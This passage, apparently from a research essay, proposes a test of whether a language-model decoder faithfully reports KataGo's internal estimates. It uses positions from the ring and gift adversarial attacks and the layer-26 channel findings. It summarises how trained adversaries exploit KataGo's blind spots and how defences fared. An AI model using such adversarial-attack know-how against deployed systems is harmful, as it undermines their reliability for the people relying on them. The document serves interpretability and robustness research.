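| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
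| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The ring attack's success rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. But the attackers needed much less computing power than the defenders. The separate adversary used less than 5% of the computing power it took to train the program it beat.

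The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and relies on capturing one back. The superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, then blocks the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

Nobody appears to have published a defence in 2025 or 2026 that stops newly trained adversaries. KataGo's training has continued, so its current networks may well be harder to beat. Either way, a decoder can be tested on KataGo's older networks, which are public and have a well-documented blind spot.

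### What KataGo computes about the ring

Wu suggests that the network may judge a group by moving along it in every direction and adding up its liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network would count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he adds that small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, should cause no trouble because they are extremely common in training, whereas large rings are so rare that learning to handle them would bring little benefit.

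Wu's evidence comes from KataGo's ownership map, which predicts who will own each point at the end of the game. He edited positions by adding or removing liberties, eyes and connections. The large error appeared when a new connection closed the ring, but not when he merely surrounded another group. This supports the claim that the ring matters, but it doesn't show that KataGo counts liberties twice, which Wu himself says is unproven.

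The transformer's failure weakens any explanation that applies only to convolutional networks. *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* also reports that convolutional networks whose layers each covered a wider area did no better. That result is less clear because those networks learned from old KataGo games.

Wang and colleagues looked at the activations directly. They made pairs of nearly identical positions, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. They broke the ring by changing the colour of one or two stones or moving a stone by one point. According to their Go expert, this left the best moves and the fate of every group unchanged and changed the score by at most one point. In two of the pairs, the ring was dead in both positions, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated them very differently.

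The activations differed most clearly at layer 26 of about 40, where two or three of the 256 channels, each a map of the board, changed across the whole board. These channels differed less when the ring was alive. The difference disappeared when the ring was already broken and the researchers moved an irrelevant stone. A version of KataGo trained to resist the attack also differed from the older version mainly in these channels.

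Tseng and colleagues write that Go programs "fail to represent" ring shapes. Wang and colleagues' comparison of activations suggests a slightly different account, because KataGo's activations change depending on whether a ring is complete. Those activations may represent only the mistaken evaluation that the group is safe, not the ring itself. Wang and colleagues compared only a few positions and did not edit the channels to see whether KataGo's evaluation changed. They also note that the error may not begin in these channels.

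Other studies of what Go networks represent have mostly used ordinary positions. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023), a professional player examined combinations of stones that a value network treats as strong or weak. Some matched human understanding of the game, and others conflicted with it.

### Building the test

These pairs are almost ready-made for testing a decoder. The truth is the same in both positions and the boards look nearly alike, but KataGo's estimates differ. A researcher would first run one version of KataGo, without search, on both positions. The ownership map gives KataGo's estimate of the group's fate, and the value head gives its estimate of who is winning. Only pairs in which these estimates clearly change would go into the test. The researcher would then ask the decoder two questions about each position:

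- Does KataGo expect the marked group to survive?
- Which side does KataGo expect to win?

The question to the decoder has to mention KataGo. If it were just "Is this group alive?", a decoder could correctly answer "no" without reporting KataGo's view.

The table shows what two ideal decoders would output, assuming that the group belongs to KataGo and is large enough to decide the game. "Alive, win" means that the group lives and KataGo wins.

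| Position | Truth | KataGo's estimate | Decoder that reads the estimate | Decoder that analyses the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ring that can't be saved | Dead, loss | Alive, win | Alive, win | Dead, loss |
| The same ring, broken by one stone | Dead, loss | Dead, loss | Dead, loss | Dead, loss |
| Complete ring that is safe | Alive, win | Alive, win | Alive, win | Alive, win |
| Ordinary group that can't be saved | Dead, loss | Dead, loss | Dead, loss | Dead, loss |

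Only the first row distinguishes the two decoders, but the other rows are necessary because a decoder that always answered "alive" would get the first row right and fail the second and fourth. The decoder should therefore count as successful only if it answers "alive" for the complete ring and "dead" for the broken one. If it answers "dead" both times, it follows the truth. If it answers "alive" both times, it may be guessing, or its bridge may have lost the difference between the two positions.

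KataGo already outputs these estimates, so the decoder's answers can be checked against them, though the answers add no new information. A decoder that gives its own analysis here instead of KataGo's estimate can't be trusted on questions that KataGo's output heads don't cover.

### Where might "the group is dead" come from?

Suppose the decoder reports that KataGo predicts the ring will die, but the ownership map shows that KataGo predicts it will live. The decoder has misreported KataGo's prediction, for one of two possible reasons. It may have reconstructed the board from KataGo's activations and worked out the group's fate itself. Or the activations may contain the information that the group is doomed, even though it doesn't affect KataGo's output. The second would be a valuable discovery, and it is realistic, because Leela's forgotten puzzles show that a network can represent a winning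 line and still play a different move.

The two explanations predict different results:

| Experiment | If the decoder analyses the board | If KataGo holds the information |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same language model a written board and no activations | It still answers "dead" | It does worse |
| Train a small probe to recognise dead groups in ordinary positions, then apply it to the ring | The probe may well say "alive" | The probe says "dead" at some layer |
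| Remove what the probe detects from the activations, but leave the stones readable | The decoder still answers "dead" | The decoder stops answering "dead" |

The third experiment is the most informative, because it changes the suspected source of the answer without changing the board. The researcher would have to confirm that the decoder can still name every stone. A negative result would be weaker evidence, since KataGo might store the same information in a second form that the probe doesn't detect.

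The same edit can show whether KataGo uses the information. If removing the information changes KataGo's ownership map in ordinary positions but not in ring positions, KataGo uses it only in ordinary positions. Adding the information would prove less. If a researcher inserts a strong signal for "dead" and KataGo begins to defend the ring, this shows that KataGo can respond to the signal, but the signal may have been absent before the edit.

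Another intervention would change KataGo's estimate without changing the ring's true status. The researcher could copy the two suspicious channels at layer 26 from the run on the broken ring into the run on the complete one. If KataGo's estimate then changed from "alive" to "dead", a decoder that reads the estimate from later layers should change its answer too, while a decoder that analyses the board would answer "dead" both times. If KataGo's estimate did not change, the channels would reflect the error rather than cause it, and the experiment would not test the decoder.

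A decoder can also be tested on two versions of KataGo from different points in its training. The version from before December 2022 misevaluates many rings that later versions evaluate correctly. When both versions are given the same board with one of these rings, a decoder should describe their internal states differently.

### Who decides whether the group is dead?

Engines normally supply the correct answers for such a test. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, for example, took its reference evaluations from KataGo with 1,000 visits per query. KataGo can't supply the answers here because the test is about its own errors. More search often corrects these errors, but not reliably. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions that an expert had chosen as its last chance to win.

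The end of the game also doesn't show whether a group was already dead at an earlier move. KataGo lost the ring in the game described above, but it could have saved the group until move 189, so a label of "dead" at move 150 would be wrong. The test positions should come from after the group can no longer be saved, and a strong player has to find that point by hand.

Simplified positions would be easier to label. Wang and colleagues built one by hand with few moves left, and Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer misjudges rings even on an 11-by-11 board. A program might be able to check every continuation in positions this small. Wu also spent several hours making contrasting examples for KataGo's training, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. These examples could serve as test positions for networks trained before he added them.

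### Does the language model know enough Go?

The test can reveal a decoder's own analysis only if the decoder can analyse the position correctly. A language model that can't tell whether a ring is dead may pass because it has no better answer to substitute for KataGo's, and a stronger language model with the same training might fail.

This is a serious worry in Go. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* tested the Go language model LoGos on 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in where one stone is placed. In the first position, a certain move leaves an enemy group with a single liberty (atari), while in the second the group has an extra liberty, so the same move is not atari. LoGos got both positions right in only 14.6% of pairs, and in 58.1% it answered "atari" both times. It recognised threats against groups of two stones 69.8% of the time, compared with 58.0% for groups of five or more.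 The rings are usually much larger than five stones, and judging whether they are dead is harder than counting one liberty.

*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which introduced LoGos, goes further and claims that no current language model correctly understands how Go terms apply to the board. That claim may no longer hold for the newest general-purpose models. The researcher should first give the decoder's language model the written positions and ask whether each ring is dead. If the decoder then passes the test, the result is informative only for positions where the language model answered correctly from the written position alone.

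If there are too few of those, the researcher could put the truth in the prompt, for example by stating that an expert considers the group dead, and then ask for KataGo's estimate. A decoder that reads this estimate should still answer that KataGo evaluates the group as alive. This would show whether the decoder can keep KataGo's estimate separate from information about the truth, but not whether the decoder normally analyses positions itself.

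### Positions unlike the training data

Large rings are rare in ordinary games, so a decoder trained on such games will have seen few activations like these. If it answers wrongly, the cause may be unfamiliar input rather than a habit of analysing the board itself. Comparing its answers on the broken ring helps separate these causes, because that ring is nearly as unusual as the complete one. Easy questions about stones and liberties also help. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* explains that KataGo's input includes liberty counts, so a decoder might correctly report both that a ring is nearly out of liberties and that KataGo expects it to survive. If the decoder gets the liberties or the stones wrong, its answer about life and death deserves little weight.

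Adding ring positions to the decoder's training data would make them familiar, but it would also undermine the test, because the decoder could learn that KataGo rates rings as safe. It could then recover the board, answer "alive" whenever it finds a ring, and pass the test on both the complete and the broken ring without reading KataGo's estimate. The comparison between older and newer versions of KataGo would expose this shortcut, as long as the decoder isn't told which version it is reading. Training the decoder on rings and testing it on the gift attack would also guard against the shortcut, because the rule about rings doesn't help there.

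### Has anyone run the test?

Nobody appears to have published this test or a similar one. LLAMIA, a system by S I and colleagues, reads a chess network, and its small Go version only predicts human moves. Tomlin and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary games with comments. Wang and colleagues studied the positions this test needs but used no language model.

A decoder for this test would need training on questions about groups and whether they will survive. It could read KataGo's prediction from the activations just before the output heads, where the prediction should be almost complete. It would also have to read the layers before and after layer 26, or the corresponding layers of a newer network, to show whether KataGo represents the danger earlier and then loses it.
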